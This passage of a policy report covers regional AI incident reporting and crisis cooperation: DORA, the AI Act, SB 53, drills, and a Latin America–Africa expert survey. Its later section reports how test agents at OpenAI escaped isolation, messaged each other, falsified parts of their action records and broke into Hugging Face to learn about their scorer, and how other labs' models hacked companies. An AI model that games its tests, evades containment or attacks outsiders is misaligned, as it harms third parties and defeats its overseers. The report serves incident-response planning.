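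DORA's rule would still miss a regional pattern, because each firm checks only its own record. Suppose a faulty AI model causes one small failure at each of five banks in five countries. No bank has had a recurring incident, so none has to report one. A regional centre could recognise the pattern only if banks also sent it reports of minor incidents, which would mean far more paperwork.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point out that certain state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists discovered them. A regional arrangement that relies only on developers' reports would have missed them.

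A third fault is a threshold that nobody can measure in time. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this, a developer's lawyers would have to list the obligations, decide what would infringe each one and work out how an infringement would appear in the company's data. They are unlikely to finish this work during an emergency.

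SB 53 sets very high numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues object that moderately severe incidents fall below them. The objection is only partly fair, because the thresholds define catastrophic risk, which matters for two of the law's four reporting triggers. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report the incident however small the damage. But the paper's example, a breach that causes documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims, probably would not have to be reported.

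DORA's thresholds are lower and easier to check. They include more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 clients, an incident lasting more than 24 hours, an effect in at least two member states, and costs above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues quote these correctly but leave out how they combine. According to the European Commission, an incident must affect critical services and either meet two of the thresholds or involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss.

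Suppose a bank with two million customers cannot process payments for three hours, and 150,000 of them notice. That is only 7.5% of its customers, but it meets one threshold because it is more than 100,000. The outage also exceeds DORA's two-hour downtime threshold for a critical service. The bank has to report the incident, and a duty officer could work this out in minutes without knowing whether AI was involved.

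The last fault is applying rules for single events to ongoing harms. Some chatbot users are in distress every week, in every country, so a trigger based on the presence of harm would either always be active or never activate. Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, then decide what change in the rate should count as an incident. The data for this are scarce and mostly belong to the developers, who don't yet use the same categories. OpenAI has measured risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential".

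Neighbouring states could use the same method for attacks on infrastructure. If a region's power companies normally record 25 serious intrusion attempts a week, and the attempts are independent, chance alone would push the weekly number above 40 only about once in ten years, so a week with 41 would justify an alert. But real attacks come in waves, so the states would have to base the alert threshold on their own records.

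| | AI Act | SB 53 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report before harm | No | Only for a model that deceives its developer | Yes, for a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss |
| Several small incidents | No rule for combining them | No rule for combining them | Count as one if they share a root cause and together meet the criteria |
| Numerical thresholds | None | More than 50 people or $1 billion, for catastrophic risk | 10% of clients or 100,000 clients; 24 hours, or 2 hours of downtime; two member states; €100,000 |

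DORA is also the most helpful to neighbours. Authorities in another member state receive a report if the incident began there or significantly affects that state, and the report must be as detailed as the original and not anonymised. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state's emergency managers have a direct link to developers that their European counterparts lack. But in AGORA's text of the law, the only bodies that may then receive the reports are the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. A power company in another country would depend on the federal government to pass the warning on.

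Firms may be unprepared even when a rule is well designed. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Sweden's financial regulator examined 50 firms and concluded in May 2026 that many did not meet DORA's requirements. Weak points included their crisis and recovery plans.

### What a common reporting form would add

In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, some compulsory and some optional, such as the date, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries keep their own laws but record incidents in the same terms.

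If A and B both used the framework, an analyst could compare their reports and notice that two utilities had failed in the same week while using the same model. The analyst would probably miss this in free-text reports in two languages. The OECD's definitions also separate an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Gomez and colleagues note that rules and databases differ on whether near misses count. The separate label would let a state count near misses without inflating its figures for actual harm.

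People who share categories may still apply them differently. Two energy ministries could disagree about how serious a blackout was, as the assessors of past disease events did in the test of the health regulations. Neighbouring states could reduce this problem by having their officials rate the same ten invented incidents and then discuss where their ratings differ.

A form also creates no duty to report and no deadline for reporting. Gomez and colleagues write that triggers depend on definitions, which in turn depend on data that somebody holds. The OECD framework improves the definitions, but it cannot give a power company the developer's logs, so the part of the form that describes the model may stay blank until long after the emergency.

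### Drills in Southeast Asia and Europe

Southeast Asia's national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have practised together every year since 2006 in the ASEAN CERT Incident Drill, which Singapore organises. Teams from ASEAN and from partners such as Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea receive details of an invented attack in stages, analyse them and recommend a response. The 2024 drill focused on attacks that use AI.

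The drill keeps contact lists current and gives smaller teams practice with difficult technical problems. Whether members then fix the problems it exposes is harder to tell, because public accounts usually give the theme and the participants but not who struggled. After two decades of annual drills, members still use different protocols and procedures. Engineers can discover that two countries' procedures conflict, but the governments of those countries have to change them.

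ENISA has published more about the failures in its own exercise series, Cyber Europe. In the first exercise, in November 2010, more than 150 experts from about 70 public bodies responded to a simulated loss of internet connections between countries. Afterwards, 55% of the countries were not confident they could quickly find the right person to call in a real crisis, even with the directories they had. ENISA also concluded that private companies should take part.

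Governments acted on that finding within two years, letting companies join in 2012. The contact problem took longer to address. EU-CyCLONe began only in 2020, and it is still not settled who should call an AI developer.

Later exercises have been larger and closer to the emergencies that AI planners worry about. The 2022 scenario was an attack on hospitals and health services. In June 2024, more than 1,000 experts, including staff from 30 national cybersecurity agencies, rehearsed an attack on energy companies during a dispute with a fictional foreign power. This scenario is fairly similar to the attack on A, B and C, and much of what participants practised would apply whether or not the attackers used AI.

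These exercises are poor at showing whether governments would refuse to help in a real crisis. Participants know the date in advance, have set aside the time, and give up nothing by offering help. If European governments had held an exercise in 2019, all of them could have promised Italy the masks that none of them sent in early 2020. Organisers could make exercises more realistic by having two states need the same response team and asking ministers to decide which goes without, though the ministers would still know that no voter would suffer from their decision.

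### Rehearsing a loss of control

Exercises on loss of control are rarer and have mostly involved researchers or one country's officials. RAND published findings in 2025 from an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as senior US officials after a destructive cyberattack that uncontrolled AI agents might have carried out. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or the AI itself.

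That finding is important for neighbouring states because they may act on different explanations, whereas a single government can settle on one. If state A blames a runaway model and state B blames A's army, A may ask B to disconnect its data centres just as B is preparing for a conflict. A regional version of the exercise could give each team different evidence and measure how long they take to agree. Players in such games only act out decisions, so their choices are weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Governments are also not bound to fix the problems the players find.

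### The G7's plan for AI exercises

The G7's financial authorities already practise responding to cyberattacks together. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes an exercise on 18 May 2026 in which finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities faced a large simulated attack on all seven countries. It followed a similar exercise in 2024 with 23 authorities. The 2026 exercise tested improvements that came from earlier simulations and workshops on response, recovery and crisis communication.

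Testing earlier improvements is good practice, and many exercise programmes never do it. But the group's statement does not specify the original weaknesses or the improvements, and it mentions no failures, so outsiders cannot judge whether anything works better. It also does not describe the attack as involving AI.

In October 2026, G7 ministers and central bank governors meeting in Bangkok approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, Colliander reports, citing Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama. Authorities would simulate AI-driven attacks, test their responses and use the results to revise their crisis handbooks. Private banks might take part in some scenarios.

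The threat is plausible enough to justify these tests and exercises. Colliander describes attacks on large South Korean banks that exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, reportedly with the help of advanced AI tools. The International Monetary Fund found that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely managed to fix a weakness before attackers used it. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that reliance on shared providers can let one incident reach several institutions. Such an incident would be a good exercise scenario because every authority would want the same supplier's attention.

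It is less clear how firmly the G7 has committed to the exercises. The French presidency's communiqué says only that ministers discussed AI's effect on cyber risks and ways to strengthen collective preparedness, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* treats as partial confirmation of press reports about the exercises. Officials had not announced a date by mid-October, and the United States is due to take over the presidency before many exercises could take place. The plan also covers only financial authorities, so the energy ministries and civil protection agencies that would handle a blackout would need separate exercises.

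## What experts in Latin America and Africa say is feasible

The African Union (AU), which includes every African state, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Latin America has no regional AI framework. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025–26 study by Ebner, Jamal and fellow students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, compared the two regions, partly to find out which kinds of cooperation on AI risk experts consider realistic. It drew on a survey of 17 people and on interviews. The survey sample is very small, but few other studies have asked experts in these regions.

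### Who answered and how worried they were

The 17 respondents included diplomats, technical experts, academics, policymakers, and staff of companies, civil society groups and international organisations. Fourteen of them (82%) rated their concern about catastrophic AI risk at six or more out of ten. This may overstate how worried experts are in general, because worried people are more likely to answer a survey on the subject.

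Respondents rated their own region's capacity to anticipate AI risks at 5.41 out of 10 on average, with scores from 3 to 8. Those from Latin America and Africa averaged 5.18 and diplomats averaged 5.83, but the groups are so small that this difference means little.

Respondents considered military use of AI the most severe risk. When the study combined severity with likelihood, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure ranked second. Loss of control ranked lowest for severity, although ten of the 17 respondents rated it high or very high. They probably answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and might rank loss of control higher now.

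The experts had little trust in AI companies, which scored 2.54 out of 5 across five qualities, including trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information. Researchers scored highest, at 3.67. Few company employees took part, which may have lowered the companies' score. Ebner and colleagues found that employees did not rate their own sector significantly differently from how everyone else rated it, but a test with so few people could hardly have detected a difference.

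Cooperation is possible despite distrust. In February 2026 the African Union's executive, the AU Commission, signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure (African Union, 2026). The agreement is about development rather than emergencies, but it gives African officials contacts at one frontier developer.

Ebner and colleagues report that they struggled to reach African experts and that some who had agreed to an interview cancelled at the last minute. They also acknowledge that the participants may not be typical, that most were men, and that many skipped the open questions. They do not state how many Africans answered the survey, but the combined average for Latin America and Africa is consistent with a group of eleven, probably nine Latin Americans and two Africans. The comparison between the regions therefore relies mainly on documents.

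### Sharing reports but not models

Respondents thought the most feasible forms of cooperation were capacity building (training people and strengthening institutions), incident reporting, and shared categories of risk. They considered it least feasible to share the details of advanced models or access to computing power.

Ebner and colleagues suggest that states and companies hold back technical help because they compete with each other. Interviewees similarly thought companies were unlikely to reveal how their models work while they can make money from them. A shared list of risks or a basic incident report, by contrast, does not require anyone to give away a commercial secret.

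No larger survey of experts in these regions appears to have covered the same questions, but other evidence helps answer some of them. Shared risk categories look achievable. According to ICT4Peace, a 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group found that major powers including Brazil and South Africa are converging on four categories of extreme AI risk. These include offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, and large-scale manipulation of information. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a Cambridge analysis of 327 policy documents from the AU, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, also found a practical, flexible approach to shared safety aims. Both studies cover governments' stated aims, which are easier to agree on than how to pay for them.

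Incident reporting may be harder than respondents expect. States can already use the OECD's common form instead of designing their own. But many health offices need clearance before they can report an outbreak, even though they are required to report it, and an AI scheme could easily run into the same problem.

Sharing computing power may be easier than the respondents think, at least for research. ASEAN's members already share a small high-performance computer, and the African Union's strategy lists shared computing platforms among the benefits of regional cooperation. The respondents may have had frontier models in mind, which need far more computing power than Latin America or Africa has to spare.

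Expert opinion is good evidence of what governments are likely to refuse, because diplomats hear those refusals at work, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a scheme would work in an emergency. The study also deals mainly with anticipating and reducing risks, so its results are weak evidence of whether a state would send engineers to a neighbour during a blackout.

Even the easier forms of cooperation need political support. Respondents most often named political priority as the resource their region lacked, closely followed by legal authority and funding. Two-thirds of the answers about barriers mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments.

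### Latin America without a framework

Among Latin American respondents, 77.8% called the absence of a regional framework a constraint. The study does not give the count, but in a survey of 17 people it can only be seven out of nine. Even if those nine were a random sample of the region's experts, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. One interviewee, however, thought the lack of a strong framework gave countries useful flexibility.

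Five of the nine experts rated the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two to three years at only 2 out of 5, mostly citing political disagreements and difficulties with coordination. Interviewees said progress depends heavily on elections and shifts in ideology. They also doubted that any of Latin America's smaller alliances had enough members or political weight to pass something like the EU's AI Act.

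Ebner and colleagues therefore recommend starting with non-binding principles and informal diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks that include researchers, companies and civil society. Their own respondents were lukewarm about informal diplomacy. Four of the nine rated its effectiveness at 1 or 2 out of 5, and two gave it a 3. One interviewee was more positive, saying such talks had helped adjust details of regulation that officials might otherwise have missed. The record of the Mekong disease network supports this view.

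Respondents were almost evenly split on whether CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, should lead. Interviewees also mentioned the Organization of American States (OAS), but noted that it cannot enforce some decisions, is ideologically divided and lacks resources. They considered the Santiago Process, which uses action plans instead of binding treaties, the most developed in practice. One interviewee doubted that the region would ever coordinate its regulation and preferred to leave the task to the United Nations.

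This disagreement matters less for emergencies than for regulation. CEPAL mostly does research and advises governments, and Mercosur deals mainly with trade, so neither is an obvious contact when a power grid fails. Governments could choose who relays warnings long before they agree on who writes AI standards.

The study's country research covers Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay, which have some of the region's most developed AI policies. Ebner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to countries such as Bolivia, Peru or Ecuador. As in Southeast Asia, the states with the weakest defences may need the most help, and the study provides the least information about them.

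### The African Union's framework

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) is mainly a plan for economic and social development, but it also covers safety. It calls for a centre of excellence to analyse AI risks to critical infrastructure and political systems, an expert group on peace and security, and an annual safety conference. It also recommends public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country and any incidents they cause. These registers are close to the incident reporting that respondents thought feasible, although they are better suited to learning from past failures than to warning neighbouring countries about new ones.

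Africa's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy acknowledges that the continent needs to be able to detect AI threats, respond to them and recover. But its actions on safety, regulation and regional cooperation include no emergency plan and assign no organisation to respond. Both could still be added, since the strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, according to *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

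The African Union (AU) Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, discussed AI again in April 2026. Its *Communiqué* (2026) asked the AU Commission to report periodically on AI, including emerging risks, and to add AI tools to the Continental Early Warning System, which looks for signs of conflict. The communiqué does not make anyone responsible for handling an AI emergency, and a common African position on AI and security was still unfinished.

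Dersso and Habu (*From Optimism to AI Realism*, 2026) see the meeting as the start of a more sober approach after the Council's early enthusiasm for AI. They warn that several parts of the AU are running their own AI initiatives, which could lead to conflicting policies. They suggest building on the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. Spiniello (*Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, 2026) likewise treats the treaty and the strategy as parts of one framework. The treaty is a sensible starting point because it already encourages members to set up CERTs that exchange information about threats, but it binds only the states that have ratified it.

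Smaller groups of African countries are also coordinating on AI. The East African Community has adopted a regional AI fund and coordination framework, iAfrica reports. Six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared governance framework in July 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). The advocacy organisation Niyel led that effort, so the framework's future may depend on whether the governments take over the work.

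These agreements need national agencies to carry them out. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists fewer than 20 countries with national AI strategies by April 2026, and some of those strategies are largely unimplemented. None of the bodies proposed in Zimbabwe's new strategy was operating when iAfrica reported on it. According to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*, 49 countries have endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI, which announced an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion fund, but endorsing a declaration is much easier than staffing an office around the clock.

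Ebner and colleagues recommend the African Union's (AU) efforts as a reference for Latin America. The AU shows that a large and varied group of states can agree on priorities, but there is little evidence yet that its framework improves how they would handle an emergency.

### Regional bodies that could respond

Several organisations in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean already handle emergencies that AI could cause or worsen.

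| Body | Current work | Possible role in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Africa CDC | Disease surveillance and response | An outbreak engineered with a model's help |
| AfricaCERT | Cooperation among African CERTs | Technical warnings about an attack |
| CSIRTAmericas | The OAS's network of government CERTs | Technical warnings about an attack |
| CDEMA | Disaster management in the Caribbean | Relief after a long blackout |
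| CEPREDENAC | Disaster coordination in Central America | Relief after a long blackout |
| Pan American Health Organization | Health emergencies in the Americas | An engineered outbreak |

The AU's main AI documents do not give any African body a mandate for AI emergencies. It is unclear whether any of the bodies in the Americas has one. As in Europe and Southeast Asia, these bodies' existing duties would cover many of the effects of an AI emergency, but probably not a runaway model that has caused no visible damage.

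Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, has the clearest powers to act in an emergency within its own field. It became autonomous in 2022 and can declare a public health emergency for the whole continent, which it first did for mpox in August 2024, MyJoyOnline reports. It could also declare one for an engineered outbreak. Its formal link to AI is much narrower. In February 2026 it announced that it would support Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, in his role as the AU's champion for AI and digital health.

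African states are also better prepared for outbreaks than they were in 2021. The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) puts their average preparedness at 41.5 out of 100, up from 32.4. The GHS Index's *Africa Making Progress on Health Security; Sustained Actions & Investment Are Essential* counts 52 countries with emergency operations centres, but notes that protection against the release or misuse of dangerous organisms is still weak. These scores measure staff, laboratories and plans, so they are firmer evidence than the survey's ratings, though they do not cover AI. A continental parliamentary resolution, reported by MyJoyOnline, found that recent health emergencies had exposed poor cross-border information sharing and slow emergency purchasing.

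In the Caribbean, CDEMA has long helped small states that a single storm can overwhelm. It coordinated regional relief after Hurricane Beryl hit Grenada and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in July 2024. Responding to an AI-enabled attack on a power company would require much of the same work, such as moving fuel and checking on hospitals. CDEMA would need a technical partner to tell it how long the power might be out and whether neighbouring islands were at risk.

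CSIRTAmericas, the OAS's CERT network, could be that partner. Interviewees saw limits in the OAS, but these matter less for the network because a government needs no enforcement powers to send its neighbours a list of malicious files. The United States is also an OAS member, so a small state could use the organisation to reach American developers through their own government.

A state may need a lot of outside help after a cyberattack. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in May 2022 after ransomware hit its finance ministry and other public bodies, and Spain and the United States were among the countries that helped. A government in that position today would also need to find out whether the attackers were using an AI model and, if so, which company could cut off their access. CSIRTAmericas and CDEMA could prepare for that with a shared contact list and one joint exercise, without waiting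 for the region to choose between CEPAL and Mercosur.

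## The AI incidents of 2026 and the governments' responses

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face's staff could tell that the attacker was an AI system, but not who was operating it. The operator was OpenAI, which did not know that the attacking system was its own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack grew out of an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents (running copies of the models) from the internet and from each other, but some had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents got around the isolation and exchanged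 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. They took a limited amount of private data and some passwords, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The timeline below also uses two accounts that OpenAI published in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first public notice from the victim, Hugging Face.

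| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team, which also sees some of the messages |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal OpenAI service; staff rebuild it and restart the tests | OpenAI's security team knows about the security breach, but the leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
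| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers | Hugging Face, at some point in the days before 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public knows that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | Neither company has connected the attack to OpenAI's tests |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it starts stopping the tests | OpenAI knows about the attack on itself only |
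| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | Both realise that they may be investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first call to 16 July, based on a talk two OpenAI employees gave in August.

OpenAI could have acted about seven weeks earlier. The team that saw the agents' messages in late May had the most important information, but the people handling the July outage did not know about the message board. They closed the security holes they could see and restarted the tests. An agreement between governments could not have fixed this, because the warning had not yet reached the right people inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI responded, so this part of the account relies on OpenAI's own word, which is believable because it makes the company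 look bad.

Two organisations can also discuss the same attack without realising it. When OpenAI called Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only whether its data was safe, which gave no one a reason to compare evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its records also contained the address of an OpenAI server and the name of an outside account that the agents had used. Neighbouring CERTs could include such traces in their first message to each other, since a description like "an AI agent attacked us" would have fitted several incidents that summer.

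The attack took less time than most reporting rules allow for filing a report. In less than 13 hours, over a Saturday night and Sunday morning, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. A regional contact point that opened on Monday would have missed all of it, and even a report filed at a 24-hour deadline would have come too late.

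OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Its new procedure for the most severe alerts may be more useful to other organisations. Staff should now pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. States could write a similar default into a joint plan, so that a warning takes effect unless somebody finds a reason to cancel it. This works for precautions that cause little disruption, but it would be reckless for shutting down a power line.

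Early public statements about the incident were incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models had been seeking the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the models were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that many agents already had the answers. OpenAI also first described the main model as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it had never intended to release that model. Neither correction would have changed what Hugging Face needed to do that week. States that receive a first warning from a neighbour should expect such details to change, and the state that sends the warning should not have to apologise for correcting it.

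Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. It meets the definition used by Somani and colleagues at RAND, because human oversight failed to constrain the agents. It probably does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI could switch the models off. However, OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of internal models, and then found another version running on 29 July. Finding every copy would be much harder in data centres owned by another organisation.

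### How the reports reached governments

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to an official quoted in a Reuters report of 31 July, carried by Euronext. Anthropic had announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so the Commission probably learned of that intrusion no more than a day before the public did.

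If the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI reported well within the five days that the EU's voluntary code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether the events of late May already called for a report, because agents had reached the internet against the company's rules but had not yet broken into another company. Most reporting rules leave that judgement to the developer, and the people who would have had to make it did not have all the facts.

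A less prominent incident raises more doubts about prompt reporting. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Hugging Face's security team found the attack there and disclosed it publicly, so OpenAI's role was likely to come out anyway, but few people watch a dormant wiki. If the wiki report arrived months late, that would suggest that companies report incidents more quickly when somebody else might do so first.

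OpenAI has pointed out that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training and testing. It also said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to PYMNTS, but neither point would reassure a government whose agencies are not among them.

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The July agents arguably came close to the law's trigger for models that deceive their developers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents reasoned about fooling an automatic scorer, not people, and the trigger also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", but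 whatever the right legal answer, the state's emergency managers had no right to a report on it.

In August, the European Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). On 11 September, a spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

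In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

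This is a reasonable pace for a regulator that may have to defend a fine in court, but it also confirms that enforcement cannot replace a warning system. Three months after the attack, the Commission was still asking where in Europe the incidents had effects, which a power company or a hospital would need to know on the first day.

### Whether developers would have to report the next one

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the market, while the agents escaped from an internal test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market and that Article 55 ties the duty to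 report serious incidents to market access.

The July attack involved two models. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, although the agents ran it with reduced safeguards. The other, an internal research model, did most of the damage. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the Act did not apply. A reporting duty that depends on whether a commercial model was involved is a poor basis for emergency planning, because Hugging Face's servers were compromised either way.

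The Commission may take a broader view. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also treats the question as open. The voluntary code covers a model's whole life cycle, but it applies only to companies that have signed it. The exemption will matter more if developers begin to keep their strongest models for their own use, since those models would be the most able to cause a serious incident.

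*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the EU and US states. The table compares each recommendation with the events of July.

| Recommendation | How it bears on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A regulator might have heard in late May that agents were reaching the internet |
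| Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | The duty to report would not depend on which model took part |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI, by invitation |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were before 20 July |
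| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators had to reconstruct the times of the agents' messages |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI's team might have had less reason to wait, if fear of penalties played any part |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own tests for the same weaknesses |

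For neighbouring states, tracing agents to their operators is probably the most valuable of these. A government that knows which company to call can ask it to stop the attack, even if no law requires the company to answer. Tracing is also technically difficult, because an agent trying to avoid detection may remove whatever identifies it. Labels would therefore work best for accidents caused by agents that have no reason to hide.

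Near-miss reporting could produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If 1% of 20,000 agents tried to get around a restriction, and each attempt counted as a near miss, a single test would generate 200 reports. Companies could instead file one report for each underlying weakness, as European banks do with recurring small failures. OpenAI would then have filed one report in May about agents sending each other messages, and a regulator would have had a fair chance of noticing it.

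None of the seven recommendations requires a regulator that receives a report to warn other countries, so A, B and C would still depend on somebody in California or Washington thinking to warn them.

### What a handful of incidents can show

By autumn 2026, the publicly known cases involved at least four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

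These cases are good evidence that AI agents can break out of a test at a leading company and attack strangers, and that their developer can fail to notice for more than a week. One well-documented case is enough to establish this and to justify naming a contact point and rehearsing a call to a developer.

The known incidents are a poor guide to how often such incidents occur. GovAI notes that the public learned about them only because companies, their victims, independent researchers or government evaluators disclosed them. An intrusion into a small firm with no security staff could easily remain unknown. The number of known cases may therefore rise because companies are looking harder, even if their models are behaving better.

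The absence of a catastrophe so far is only mildly reassuring, because a handful of incidents can't rule out even an intolerable rate of catastrophe. If one incident in three became a catastrophe, which is far higher than most people would guess, five incidents in a row would still end without one about 13% of the time (0.667^5 ≈ 0.13). The details of the incidents give better reasons to think that most will stay small. The agents in July were pursuing a narrow goal, and some of them refused to take part.

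The incidents were also easier to handle than many that emergency planners worry about. Hugging Face, a technology company, detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI cooperated once it knew what had happened, and no government suspected another of being responsible. Nobody lost power or medical care. The incidents therefore provide almost no evidence about how neighbouring governments would behave if their hospitals were failing and each had reason to blame the other. They do show that finding the cause can take days even when both sides want to find it.

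### What a region without close ties would have learned

If A, B and C had no AI safety institute, no office in contact with OpenAI and no close intelligence relationship with Washington, they would have missed less in July than those gaps suggest. Both companies published what they knew, and even European officials, with their legal powers, could hardly have learned of OpenAI's role before OpenAI did.

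Getting public information to the people who needed it took longer. On 21 July, Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice that passed on what Hugging Face had disclosed five days earlier. Thai companies that used the platform could have spent those days changing their passwords. Three neighbouring states could reduce this delay at almost no cost if one of them read the developers' and platforms' security notices every day, including weekends, and sent the other two a short summary.

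Hugging Face had begun using open models to contain the attack before OpenAI contacted it. This is encouraging for states that worry about losing access to American AI services, although few energy ministries have staff as skilled as Hugging Face's.

The public heard about the hijacking of the German wiki only after the July intrusion, so good public information would not have helped in that case. A region without ties to the company could have gone months without knowing about it.

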